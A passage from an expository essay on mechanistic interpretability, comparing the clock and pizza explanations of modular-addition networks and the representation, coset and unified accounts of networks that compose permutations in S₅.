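Those who consider the clock and pizza one algorithm can reply that trained networks do not follow either formula exactly. In the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, accompanying circles made the logits almost the same as a clock's, while the published clock network sends a disc to its neurons at frequency 21. If the dependence on a − b varies gradually among networks that all add their embeddings, it is a poor way to separate algorithms.

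Both replies are sound, but the first is about the formulas, which do describe different procedures, while the second is about the trained networks. The second reply succeeds only if attention does little of the multiplying in those networks, and calling both procedures an approximate remainder theorem does not settle whether that is true.

### The dispute over permutation groups

Researchers had a similar disagreement about networks that compose permutations, which are reorderings of a list. The 120 reorderings of five items form a group called S₅, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, which gives another reordering. The integers modulo p also form a group under addition, so the two tasks are closely related.

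Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all tasks that combine two elements of a group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrix of a is a rotation by the angle w_k a. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, so the clock is a special case. On their account, the network looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and scores each candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product. They found that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but that the choice of representations and the order in which each network learned them were arbitrary.

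Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of reorderings of five and six items, and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case in which the matrices are 1 and −1. More than 99% of the neurons took nearly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup, a smaller group inside the large one. In one example, a neuron assigns each of the two inputs a value of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the values cancel exactly when the product sends item 1 to position 5. The neuron then outputs zero. There are 25 such pairs of items and positions, which are enough to identify every reordering.

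They tested this by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 0%, while reversing both gave 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, a result they say the matrix account does not predict. They also argued that the two accounts cannot be equivalent, because S₅ has 156 subgroups and far fewer basic representations.

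Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups of researchers had described the neurons correctly. Each neuron depends on a single representation and is constant on cosets. A neuron has both properties exactly when its weights come from a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For one four-dimensional representation of S₅, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors.

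This structure explained why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The favoured representation has a smallest set of 5 vectors, and the other has a smallest set of 10. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, so the favoured representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

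Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy without trying every input. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy and save time. On 100 networks trained on S₅, the program based on cosets always gave a bound of 0%. The program based on their own explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave 0% for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit the explanation. Wu and colleagues warn that a bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the program's assumptions may be too pessimistic.

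They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. The result of an intervention may therefore match a prediction and still fit several explanations.

The parallel only partly supports the one-algorithm side. The two accounts of the permutation networks described the same neurons, and both could be true. But the clock and pizza formulas predict different scores for the same pair, so they cannot both be exactly true of one circle.

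The coset account also leaves open how the neurons' weights combine, as Wu and colleagues point out. The approximate theorem has the same gap, and so does the template of McCracken and colleagues, who cite the coset circuits as evidence that it may extend to all groups. Neurons fire on approximate cosets whether their two phases are equal or independent, but the scores keep the pizza's dependence on a − b only when the phases are equal.

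McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves and confirmed that accuracy stayed at 100%. That check runs the network on every pair, so it does not measure how much the template explains by itself. A guarantee like the one Wu and colleagues computed would need each circle's frequency, phases and output weights. At that level of detail, the clock and the pizza would require different proofs.
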